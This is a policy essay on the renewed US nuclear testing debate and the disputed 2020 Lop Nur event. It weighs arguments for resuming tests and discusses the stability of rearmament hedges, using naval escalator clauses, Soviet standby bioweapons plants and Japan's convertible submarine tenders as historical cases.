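On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He added that the process would begin immediately (Losey, 2025, *Experts*, Defense News).

It was unclear what the process was. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Pentagon does not test nuclear weapons, while the Energy Department tests them constantly without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant missiles. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended "resuming testing" as a way to make sure the arsenal works. Two days later, Energy Secretary Chris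 Wright said that the tests then under discussion were "not nuclear explosions".

Other governments took the order seriously. In November, a United Nations committee voted 168 to 1 to back the test ban treaty, with only the United States opposed (Deen, 2025, *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

As the New START treaty expired in early February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Fox News' *Mysterious 2020 explosion in China had hallmarks of nuclear test* reports that he also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling" them. This means exploding the device in a large underground chamber, where the air gap weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock.

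China called the allegations "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion and ruled out an earthquake or mining. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports his explanation of "equal basis". He said the United States would not return to huge atmospheric explosions but would match what China and Russia were doing.

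### One faint signal

Outside experts were much less certain. Ben Dando, who leads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and recorded at a single station, so it could also have been natural. "We can't really confirm or deny" a nuclear test, he said.

The station belongs to the test-ban organisation's monitoring network. The organisation found two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not identify their cause, whereas Yeaw had spoken of a single explosion. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found no unusual activity at Lop Nur in satellite images and no conclusive evidence of a test.

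A rough calculation helps explain why the signal fits such different stories. For underground tests in the hard rock of Kazakhstan, seismologists relate magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by approximately

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tons of TNT, if the device was packed tightly against the rock. Decoupling can reduce the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the same reading could come from a nuclear explosion of nearly 400 tons, which fits the American accusation. The formula is unreliable for events this small and applies only if the event was an explosion.

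Floyd said that his organisation had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test, but that its monitors can only observe explosions of about 500 tons or more. Yeaw replied that a treaty whose monitors miss smaller tests is "basically a fig leaf". He had a point, since the lack of a detection does not rule out a Chinese test below that threshold, though it is not evidence of one either.

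Inspectors on the ground could find better evidence by looking for radioactive gas or a hidden chamber, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts practised an inspection in the Namibian desert, after earlier exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. Floyd told Kommersant that one team played the inspectors and others played the state under inspection.

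### No decision and no technical need

On 24 March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government was still working out how to implement Trump's order. Nobody had discussed atmospheric tests, according to Reuters (2026), but DiNanno did not rule out underground explosions. He repeated that Russia and China were testing and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

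In May Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the heads of the weapon laboratories had again certified the arsenal as reliable without explosive tests. TASS, the Russian state news agency, summarized this as meaning that there was no technical need to resume testing, and quoted Wright as saying there "may be other reasons" for a president to order a test. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, agreed, citing geopolitical and political considerations. Russia has an interest in making an American test look political, but the quotations are consistent with what Wright had said the previous autumn.

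On 21 October 2026, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions. A year after an order that was supposed to take effect immediately, the delay was mainly due to the government not having decided what it wanted to do, rather than to problems with drills or crews.

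President Putin said in November 2025 that Russia would keep to the test ban but would have to take "adequate" measures if another nuclear power tested. Kommersant reports that the defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, received orders to prepare the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya as a precaution. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told Putin that the site could be ready at short notice.

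Outsiders cannot check that claim, and there is some reason to doubt it. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*, so Russian crews have been out of practice even longer than American ones. Russia may have maintained its site better, but its specialists are retiring too.

In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeated the promise to answer in kind and said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing. The United States has accused Russia of secret low-yield tests, which Moscow denies. If Russia has been testing secretly, an American explosion would give it a reason, under its promise, to test openly.

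### An accusation as grounds to resume

The head-start formula from the previous section suggests that test readiness could have helped little here. Suppose the American charge is true. About 67 months passed between the explosion and the public accusation. If the United States had then immediately ordered a test and needed 36 months to prepare it, China's head start would have been 103 months. Halving the preparation time to 18 months would have reduced the head start to 85 months. American intelligence may have reached its conclusion much earlier, but then the government spent the extra time deciding what to do, which faster crews would not have sped up.

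A shorter response time has a drawback when the facts are in doubt, because a government can act before anyone has had time to examine them. Let q be the probability that the charge is true, B the benefit of resuming if it is, and K the cost of resuming if it is not. Resumption makes sense only if

qB > (1 − q)K

If a mistaken resumption of testing would do three times as much harm as a justified one would do good, a government should be more than 75 per cent sure that a violation occurred before it resumes. Nothing published so far supports that much confidence. Officials with access to secret intelligence may have better grounds, but they are asking other governments to accept this without seeing the evidence.

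China's complaint about a pretext also has some basis. TASS recalls a Washington Post report from May 2020, a month before the alleged Chinese explosion, that the first Trump administration had discussed a nuclear test. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, later confirmed the discussion. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, another of Trump's former advisers, publicly called for tests. Some of the people around Trump clearly wanted to resume testing whether or not China had carried out that explosion.

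A government can want to test and still be right that its rival is cheating. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that suspicions about very low-yield tests go back many years. But a government that has wanted to test for years is likely to read ambiguous evidence as support for its charge, and other countries will give its conclusion less weight as a result.

### The case for resuming

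Yeaw and DiNanno argue that if China and Russia hold small tests while the United States holds none, the moratorium is unfair because it restrains only the United States. This would be a good argument if such tests were established, and the treaty's monitors cannot rule them out. But the argument does not show how the tests harm the United States. In the remarks that Reuters and Tandon reported, neither man explained what China and Russia had learned from explosions of a few hundred tons or why American simulations could not match it.

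Hegseth's argument that a country should make sure its weapons work would apply even if no other country were testing. The laboratories certify each year that the weapons do work, which is a fairly direct answer. A sceptic could reply that the laboratories are judging their own simulations, and that the last scientists who could compare a simulation with a real explosion are retiring. Those concerns are a reason to keep watching for problems, but they are weak grounds for a test while the laboratories report none.

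Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made a more specific case in November 2026. According to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), he argued that the old tests taught engineers how equipment survives a nuclear blast and its electromagnetic pulse, but that the models they still use were made for transistors thousands of times larger than those in a modern phone. He imagined China exploding a weapon in space, supposedly as a test, and disabling electronics across the Korean peninsula just as North Korea invades. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and would benefit from knowing whether they work, but that also makes him well placed to notice gaps in what the old tests can tell engineers about modern electronics.

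Luckey's worry deserves more attention than the dispute over June 2020, and it does not depend on whether China cheated. But the tests being considered would not address it. Only a high-altitude explosion would reproduce a pulse over a whole region, and the administration says it has not discussed atmospheric testing. Tunnel tests could still show how individual chips and circuits respond to radiation, but Sandia estimated lead times of up to five and a half years for this work, with no suitable device available. A quick explosion in a shaft would reveal almost nothing about phones, so if the government finds Luckey persuasive, it should start with laboratory simulators and with rebuilding the expertise for tunnel tests.

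### Who would learn more

The strongest objection to resuming tests is that rivals would follow and might learn more from testing than the United States would. The experts Losey interviewed agreed that other countries would use an American test as an opportunity to catch up.

The United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, or 1,054 counting those it held jointly with Britain, which is about half of the world's total. China has declared 45. Ten more tests by each country would increase the American total by 1 per cent and the Chinese total by 22 per cent. Test counts are a crude measure, since one modern experiment with good instruments may be worth many from the 1950s. Still, China probably has more questions left to answer than the United States because it has fewer results.

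Even if China is already learning from secret tests, as supporters of resumption can argue, an open return to testing would let it test new designs at much higher yields than it could hide. If the United States responded in kind to a small alleged violation, China could therefore gain far more than it did from the violation itself.

Other countries might also test. *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (Lederer, 2026) quotes Floyd as fearing a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped". Floyd runs the organisation whose purpose a test would defeat, so his warning is to be expected. But Russia has promised to respond, and India and Pakistan, which have conducted far fewer tests than China, have never signed the treaty.

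Better detection would not have this drawback. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion in a chamber about 1,000 feet under Nevada to study the signals that seismometers and gas samplers pick up from a decoupled test. NNSA (2026) cited the alleged Chinese test as the kind of explosion it wanted to be able to recognise. The experiment was in the same tunnel complex that held the leftover pipe for Sandia's effects tests. Its results cannot improve the faint recording from 2020, but they may shorten the next dispute.

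American and Chinese officials have also held informal, preliminary talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites a source who said that China raised the idea first and that the United States was open to discussing visits to test sites. China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal. A visit to Lop Nur years after the event might find nothing even if the charge is true, and China could choose what to show. But a visit would still produce evidence about Chinese conduct, which an American explosion in Nevada could not.

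## Whether an agreement is stable when both sides stand ready

Russia has promised to answer an American nuclear test with tests of its own, and both countries keep some ability to resume testing. A government that sees its rival keep this ability will probably want it too. Each side then risks a response if it cheats, as in the one-sided model of deterrence, but also has to worry that the other will resume first and faster.

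Strategists have mostly studied this problem in a more extreme case than testing, a world where states have dismantled their nuclear weapons but could rebuild them. The danger is greater there because a state with the only working weapons might use them to stop everyone else from rebuilding. A country that tests first gains knowledge, but its tests don't prevent its rival from testing.

### Weaponless deterrence

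Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea back to 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should run all the world's nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country where it stood, so the report recommended spreading the plants among the major powers. A state that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because the others could seize theirs.

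The journalist Jonathan Schell developed the idea most fully in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought earlier plans for disarmament had stalled because they seemed to need a world government to restrain cheats, and almost nobody wanted one. His alternative, "weaponless deterrence", rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.
2. If one state breaks the ban and builds an arsenal, the states it threatens can therefore build arsenals too.
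3. They can do so in time, and the violator cannot destroy their ability to do so first.
4. A state that expects this outcome has nothing to gain from breaking the ban.

The treaty would permit and regulate considerable preparations for making weapons, so that, in Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". It would also allow missile defences, so a violator with a few hidden, untested weapons would face a large and well-tested defensive system.

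The first premise is less secure than it looks. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 2008, the nuclear policy scholars Perkovich and Acton point out that weapon-making skills can die out, much as the test crews' skills did. Some components need machinists who learned the work on the job, and if those machinists left no successors, a country would have to rediscover part of the craft. Knowledge alone would deter less each decade, so Schell's scheme depends on states paying people to stay in practice.

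Ford doubts the fourth premise, that states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. A country that fears a neighbour's much larger army might prefer both having the bomb to neither having it. The prospect of its neighbour rebuilding would then not deter it from violating the agreement.

### Virtual arsenals

Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, proposed a more cautious version in a 1995 article, "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals", and a book he edited two years later. States would take their weapons apart but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material. They could still threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Unlike Schell, who wanted to abolish the weapons, Mazarr wanted to make them unavailable day to day while preserving some of their uses.

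Perkovich and Acton distinguish virtual arsenals, which a state could turn into weapons within weeks, from "surge capabilities", which would take months. They see a case for virtual arsenals, which might deter breakout and reassure allies who had relied on another country's nuclear weapons for protection and would otherwise consider building their own. They are less sure that surge capabilities would reassure those allies.

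Either kind might also make nuclear powers more willing to disarm, and there is some evidence for this. Since the 1990s the United States has cut its deployed warheads while keeping others in reserve in case relations worsened. Later administrations argued that the country could keep a smaller reserve if its factories could produce new warheads quickly. This shows that a hedge can help a government accept fewer weapons, but it doesn't show that a government would give up all of them.

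Many supporters of disarmament disliked the approach. McFarlane (1984) objected in *The Abolition*, a review for a Canadian peace newspaper, that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence, and The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint. Harald Müller, a German scholar, later argued that virtual arsenals would preserve institutions with an interest in blocking their final abolition. Perkovich and Acton expect states without nuclear weapons to find the arrangement unfair, because it would leave the former nuclear powers with much of their old advantage. They think such states might accept it temporarily, as a step towards more complete disarmament.

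These objections concern fairness and the final goal. A supporter of Schell could accept all of them and still prefer factories to missiles if the factories were safer.

### The fear of being second

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that an agreement would not be stable if both sides stood ready to resume the restricted activity. Ford notes that this worry goes back to Schelling's 1962 article on deterrence after disarmament.

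His argument starts from Schell's own first premise. A state with the right people, laboratories and materials can always rebuild, so what matters is how many weapons it could produce and how soon. Inspectors also could not be sure of finding every store of material, since the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. If a major war breaks out or looks likely, every responsible government must assume that the others will start to rebuild, so it will start too. The first to finish could destroy its enemy's facilities, or threaten to attack unless the enemy let inspectors in to dismantle them. Because being second is so dangerous, each government has reason to start before it is certain that anyone else has.

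Schell's scheme is designed to restrain a state that hopes to gain from cheating, while Schelling describes states that break the treaty out of fear, though all of them would rather have kept it. Threatening such states with a quick response makes them more afraid. Schelling concluded that "it would be a nervous world", in which governments had "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and had already chosen targets in one another's nuclear industries.

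Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. He argued that they can destroy cities, but that wars end when armies are defeated. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, yet the Confederacy fought on until its armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass argued that states would not have disarmed unless they accepted this, and that they would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

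This reply weakens the case for weaponless deterrence, because if a few nuclear weapons matter so little, the threat to rebuild a few cannot deter much either. Conventional enforcement is also easier to imagine against a small state than against Russia or China.

Bollfrass is more persuasive when he says that the urge to strike first need not be irresistible. Governments weigh the consequences, and the major powers could hardly have disarmed without first settling their worst disputes. Müller suggests the Concert of Europe as a model, according to *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton's concluding essay on responses to their study. In the Concert, the great powers after Napoleon consulted constantly and showed restraint in crises. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) likewise urges governments to pay more attention to politics than to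 the number or quality of weapons. Good relations would calm a rearmament race, but they can deteriorate after states have disarmed, and states hedge because they fear that.

Mazarr thought a race to rearm would be fairly stable because states were very unlikely to adopt doctrines of launching each weapon as soon as it was ready. Ford was unconvinced, and rightly, since a government losing a war may abandon a doctrine it adopted in peacetime.

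Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the first rebuilt weapons would act as "ballast" and steady the later stages of the race. Ford answered that if ready weapons have a steadying effect, it is hard to see why states should have dismantled them. Michael Quinlan, a British defence expert whom Perkovich and Acton cite, accepted that implication and preferred a world where a few states keep modest arsenals to one with only virtual arsenals. Small violations matter less when states keep some weapons, because ten hidden warheads change little between states that each have hundreds, but a great deal if nobody else has any.

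### Hedges as targets

The race would be much less dangerous if the winner could not destroy the loser's ability to rebuild. Schell therefore required that ability to be invulnerable. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought states could achieve this by hardening their facilities, spreading them out and burying them deep underground.

Ford doubts that digging is enough to protect a virtual arsenal. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find the submarine. If the submarine is in port and the warhead is stored apart from the missile, the enemy can attack the store, the port or the road between them. The owner therefore has to defend all of these, since an attacker may need to hit only one. Schelling had the same worry about existing proposals to store warheads apart from their missiles.

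Other states will want to verify that the factories are idle, but inspectors who visit a factory learn where it is, which makes it easier to attack. Schell suggested that states could disperse their facilities once rearmament began, but Perkovich and Acton point out that an enemy might strike before the facilities were dispersed. Mazarr conceded that there is a fairly direct trade-off between verifying the factories and protecting them from attack, and was not sure that anyone could resolve it.

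Blair wanted reserves that could survive a surprise attack even if inspectors had failed to give warning. States with such reserves could safely wait in a crisis, but they would have to protect a large industry as well as weapons. Few countries could pay for that, and a poorer country's reserves would remain exposed to a richer neighbour's bombers.

### How much time a hedge leaves for talks

Schelling suggested that the rivals might get out of a race by quickly agreeing to rebuild small, equal arsenals under the inspectors who had been monitoring disarmament. They would need time to do this, and how much time they had would depend on both sides' response times.

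A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that side A starts preparing first and needs R_A months. Side B notices after D months, takes C months to decide, and then needs R_B months. B finishes D + C + R_B months after A began, so A's lead is

D + C + R_B − R_A

D runs from the start of A's preparations, because B may notice them before A has finished anything. The time left for diplomacy, between B noticing and A finishing, is

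R_A − D

The figures below are only illustrative. They assume that B needs one month to notice and half a month to decide.

| A's response time | B's response time | A's lead | Time to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | None |
| 1 month | 6 months | 6.5 months | None |
| 6 months | 1 month | −3.5 months (B finishes first) | 5 months |

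When both sides take equally long to respond, the response times cancel out, and A's lead is 1.5 months whether they are slow or fast. But if both are slow, they have five months to find out what is happening and agree to stop. If both are fast, A finishes just as B notices, before they can talk.

B has to prepare during those five months while it negotiates, because if it started preparing only after A had finished, A's lead would grow from 1.5 months to six. Any deal must therefore be able to halt both programmes partway.

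Unequal readiness is the worst case. If A is fast and B is slow, A can have the only weapons for more than six months, and B gets no chance to talk first. B will know about this advantage and may start preparing at the first sign of tension, even if A never intends to use it. Mazarr described differences in reaction times as perhaps the most serious challenge to virtual arsenals. In the last row of the table, the fast state overtakes the slow one, but this is reassuring only if we can be sure the fast state will never start the race.

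By this reasoning, an agreement is more stable when both sides are equally slow than when both are equally fast. But the result depends heavily on early detection. If B notices nothing until A has finished, D equals R_A and the lead becomes C + R_B, which is 6.5 months for two slow states and only 1.5 months for two fast ones. States that expect to miss each other's preparations therefore have good reason to want fast hedges. A hidden stock of finished components also undermines slow readiness, because it could let a state that declared a six-month response time respond in a few days.

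Slow readiness also gives an attacker more time to act before its victim can rearm. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried about an attacker that quickly seizes some territory and stops before then. The victim would have to threaten nuclear war to recover, say, one city, and the attacker might not believe the threat. A six-month hedge gives such an attacker more time than a one-month hedge does, so states that rely on slow hedges would need enough conventional forces to defend themselves until they could rearm.

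### Why each state would still want to be fast

Suppose both sides start with response times of six months, and B pays to cut its own to one. If A then breaks the agreement, B will finish 3.5 months ahead instead of 1.5 months behind. B's officials can honestly call this a defensive improvement. But B could now also start first and gain a lead of 6.5 months, so A will want to speed up as well. Once both have response times of one month, whichever starts first again gains a lead of 1.5 months. Both sides have spent money without reducing that lead, and they have five fewer months for talks.

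A planner who considers only his own country's security will therefore tend to recommend a faster response, even though both countries would be safer if neither took the advice. The Joint Chiefs' two-month target in 1963 was advice of this kind. It did little harm because the race would have been for test data, and both countries already had thousands of weapons to protect them.

States might even redesign their weapons so that they could be built quickly. Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, noticed a similar choice in tank production. The best turret for the M-60 tank was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make it. A turret in several pieces was somewhat worse, but almost any foundry could cast the parts, so a country that expected to mobilise in a hurry might prefer it. A disarmed state could likewise favour warheads that its technicians could assemble quickly, and store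 the parts in advance. Ford calls the resulting competition a "racing race".

A treaty could try to set equal response times, but countries differ in how fast they can rearm. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, whereas the United States maintains old ones for decades, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores in a year. Mazarr also feared that a dictatorship could rearm faster than a democracy, where a legislature might object. Ford thinks evening out such differences would be hopelessly complicated.

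The two sides' response times may not need to be exactly equal, however. A treaty could set a minimum response time by banning the steps that save the most time, such as storing finished components or keeping assembly crews on alert. With response times of six and eight months, the quicker state could gain a lead of 3.5 months. That is worse than a lead of 1.5 months, but the five months for talks would remain. Verifying such a minimum would be difficult, though probably easier than making two countries' industries equally fast.

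Perkovich and Acton recommend that the nuclear powers jointly study which capabilities they could tolerate in one another, since most American research considers only what the United States needs. A joint study would at least expose the conflict before each country had built the fastest hedge it could afford.

The problem grows with the number of states. In a group of six, each has to compare itself with the fastest of the others, and one country's decision to rebuild may lead all the others to do the same. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst, wondered whether an American president would dare to activate a hedge if that meant countries around the world would rush to build nuclear weapons. Such hesitation might prevent a panic, but a violator might also conclude from it that nobody would respond.

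### Escalator clauses

Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. The Second London Naval Treaty had similar rules for warships. The United States, Britain and France signed it on 25 March 1936, after Japan had left the negotiations. Its "escalator clauses" let the parties exceed its limits if countries outside the treaty would not observe them.

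NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the full text, which contains three such clauses:

| Type of ship | Normal limit | What could raise it | What a party could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (guns) | 14-inch guns | A signatory of the 1922 Washington treaty had not accepted the limit by 1 April 1937 | Fit 16-inch guns |
| Battleships, carriers and submarines | 35,000 tons for battleships | An outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits as far as its security required, after notice and consultation |
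| Cruisers | 8,000 tons | Another power's cruiser building materially affected a party's security | Build up to 10,000 tons, after giving notice and reasons |

Under the second clause, a party had to explain exactly how far it meant to exceed the limits and why. The parties would then consult to keep the increase as small as possible, and after three months each was free to act, subject to anything they had agreed. A separate article required each party to announce the main details of any major warship at least four months before laying its keel.

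The clauses did not require proof that a treaty had been broken. This mattered because, according to the naval history site Navy General Board, the democracies lacked the solid evidence needed to accuse another power of a breach.

The first increase came almost at once, when Japan refused to accept the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937 and the maximum gun calibre rose to 16 inches. The United States had prepared for this by designing the *North Carolina* class so that builders could replace turrets holding four 14-inch guns with turrets holding three 16-inch guns. In effect, it had hedged by building readiness into the ship's design. Britain could not make the change without a long delay, because it had wanted its new battleships sooner and had already ordered 14-inch guns for the *King George V* class.

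In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan what it was building, and Japan refused to say. They gave notice under the second clause on 31 March. On 30 June, after the three months of consultation, they agreed to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. They were responding to Japan's silence and to rumours, since they had no reliable description of the Japanese ships.

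The agreement did limit competition among the three signatories. They moved together to a common ceiling, and Britain planned its next class at about 40,000 tons, below that ceiling. The American *Iowa* class used the full new allowance, according to Academic.ru's *Second London Naval Treaty*. But this was an easy test of the agreement's stability, because the signatories were friendly and had little wish to outbuild one another.

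The clauses did not restrain Japan, which laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937 with 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons. The signatories did not know the ship's size, and their new ceiling was nearly 20,000 tons below it. They might have raised the ceiling further if they had known. The outbreak of war in September 1939 ended the arrangement, because the treaty allowed countries at war to suspend its limits.

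Battleships also suited this method unusually well because they were slow to build. The *Iowa* took more than two and a half years, so three months of consultation did the signatories little harm. The same delay would be far more harmful to a state whose rival could assemble nuclear weapons in a few weeks.

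## How a rival can tell a hedge from preparation to cheat

A state can struggle to tell a rival's hedge from preparation to cheat, because the staff, stocks and exercises that make a hedge credible are also what the rival would need to cheat first. The crews who rehearsed atmospheric tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, for example, would have been just as useful to a president who wanted to break the test ban as to one responding to a Soviet violation. A state that is too suspicious may abandon a treaty its rival meant to keep, while one that is too trusting gives a cheater a head start.

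### Reading purpose from equipment

The American political scientist Robert Jervis examined a broader form of this problem in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The security dilemma is that a state's efforts to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Jervis argued that it would almost disappear if the means of defending a country looked different from the means of attacking one. Peaceful states could then recognise each other and would have some warning before an aggressor was ready. Forts are almost purely defensive because they cannot cross a border, but most equipment is more ambiguous. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

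Test aircraft and trained crews are even more ambiguous, since they do the same job for a hedger and a cheater. Jervis's observation that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always meant for attack still helps. A cheater wants surprise, while a hedge can deter only a rival that knows about it, so secrecy is evidence against a state's claim to be hedging. It isn't proof, because a state might hide a hedge to protect it from bombing, or might want only insurance and not care about deterrence.

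Governments also judge a rival's intentions by how much military capacity it builds. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why Germany wanted more arms. A rival can similarly ask whether a standby capacity is larger than a response to a violation would require. Jervis warned that such inferences often go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

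*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It considers what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. That conversion time is very close to response time. If a state can convert a technology in days, its rivals can observe little before the weapon is ready.

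Vaynman and Volpe also asked how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because inspectors who examine something used everywhere will learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Of the 24 technologies they studied, five were both hard to distinguish and widely used: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space systems since 1970. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because nobody could verify it. That interpretation is a little generous to the theory, since states did sign the convention, but Soviet conduct under it supports their worry.

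Different uses of the same technology can also become easier to distinguish. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections. The Soviet Union did not make these changes to reassure anyone, but the episode suggests that a hedging state could make its purpose clearer by choosing where and how to keep its equipment.

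### Soviet plants waiting for war

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as equipment designed to use them in war. In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation of about 40 research and production sites. The Defence Ministry funded it, and a lieutenant general headed it.

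Some of these sites were standby plants. A map in *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, a former Biopreparat manager, marks several "reserve mobilization" facilities that would start work in wartime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) gives six, probably because it counts only Biopreparat's own plants.

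The best known is Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where construction began in 1982. According to Bozheyeva and colleagues, it specialised in anthrax and had underground bunkers where machines could fill small bombs. Western experts estimated that, once mobilised, it could produce 300 metric tons of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months, but it never went into full production.

That estimate is hard to check. Bozheyeva and colleagues also report that one three-day production cycle could yield 1.5 metric tons of wet concentrate. At that rate, continuous production would yield about 150 tons in ten months, half of the estimate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* puts the capacity of the whole Biopreparat complex in 1987 at 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague a week, whereas the estimate for Stepnogorsk alone is about seven tons a week. Dried powder weighs less than wet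 concentrate, but that can hardly explain a 35-fold difference. A foreign government had little chance of judging the plant's capacity in the 1980s if experts can't agree on it after visiting.

The Soviet standby capacity was forbidden even while idle. Stepnogorsk had lines for filling weapons, and its scientists developed and tested an anthrax agent for military use. An ordinary vaccine factory with large fermenters would have been legal. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention by maintaining an offensive capability as well as an offensive programme. *Kazakhstan Biological Overview*, from the American non-proliferation organisation NTI, also concludes that Biopreparat's covert military work violated the convention.

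Moscow denied everything, and it again denied a violation after the United States and Britain complained privately in May 1990. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992 and ordered it dismantled.

One could try to defend the Soviet plants as a hedge against an American programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it ran a disinformation campaign about its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Leitenberg told Congress that the campaign did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. These claims can both be true, since the campaign could have strengthened the belief without changing the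 decision.

Even if Soviet leaders feared an American programme, they could have complained to the UN Security Council or left the convention with three months' notice. Instead they built Stepnogorsk behind a civilian biotechnology plant called Progress, which supplied it with heat, electricity and staff. The convention has no inspections, so outsiders depended on spies, defectors and accidents for evidence of violations. In 1979 an accidental anthrax release from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk killed about 70 people and greatly increased Western suspicion.

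### Japan's convertible ships

Japan's hedge was much closer to the letter of its treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped Japan's aircraft carriers at 81,000 tons, compared with 135,000 each for the United States and Britain. In the 1930s the Japanese navy built submarine tenders (ships that supply and repair submarines) whose hulls it could quickly convert into carriers. It launched the *Taigei* in 1933, the *Tsurugizaki* in 1935 and the *Takasaki* in 1936.

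The naval treaties relied on espionage and open reporting rather than inspection. Vaynman and Volpe explain that this worked because warships had big guns, heavy armour and powerful engines that merchant ships lacked. A tender, however, already belonged to the navy and differed from a carrier mainly in lacking a flight deck. A foreign attaché who recognised the ship as a tender still could not see the plans for converting it.

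The 1922 treaty forbade peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening the decks for guns of up to six inches. It put no such restriction on naval auxiliaries. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 exempted auxiliaries from its tonnage limits if they lacked certain features, such as equipment for landing aircraft on board. Japan could therefore argue that a tender with no flight deck was lawful, whatever its designers intended.

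The Japanese government also thought the treaty ratios unfair. At the London conference its spokesman complained that America's insistence on holding Japan to 60 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength, rather than 70, would leave America able to attack. Someone who accepted that view could see the tenders as a precaution, while an American planner would see them as extra carriers outside the quota. Neither reading can be dismissed, but Japan never announced the purpose of the ships or any condition for converting them, so other governments had good reason to suspect that it was preparing to cheat.

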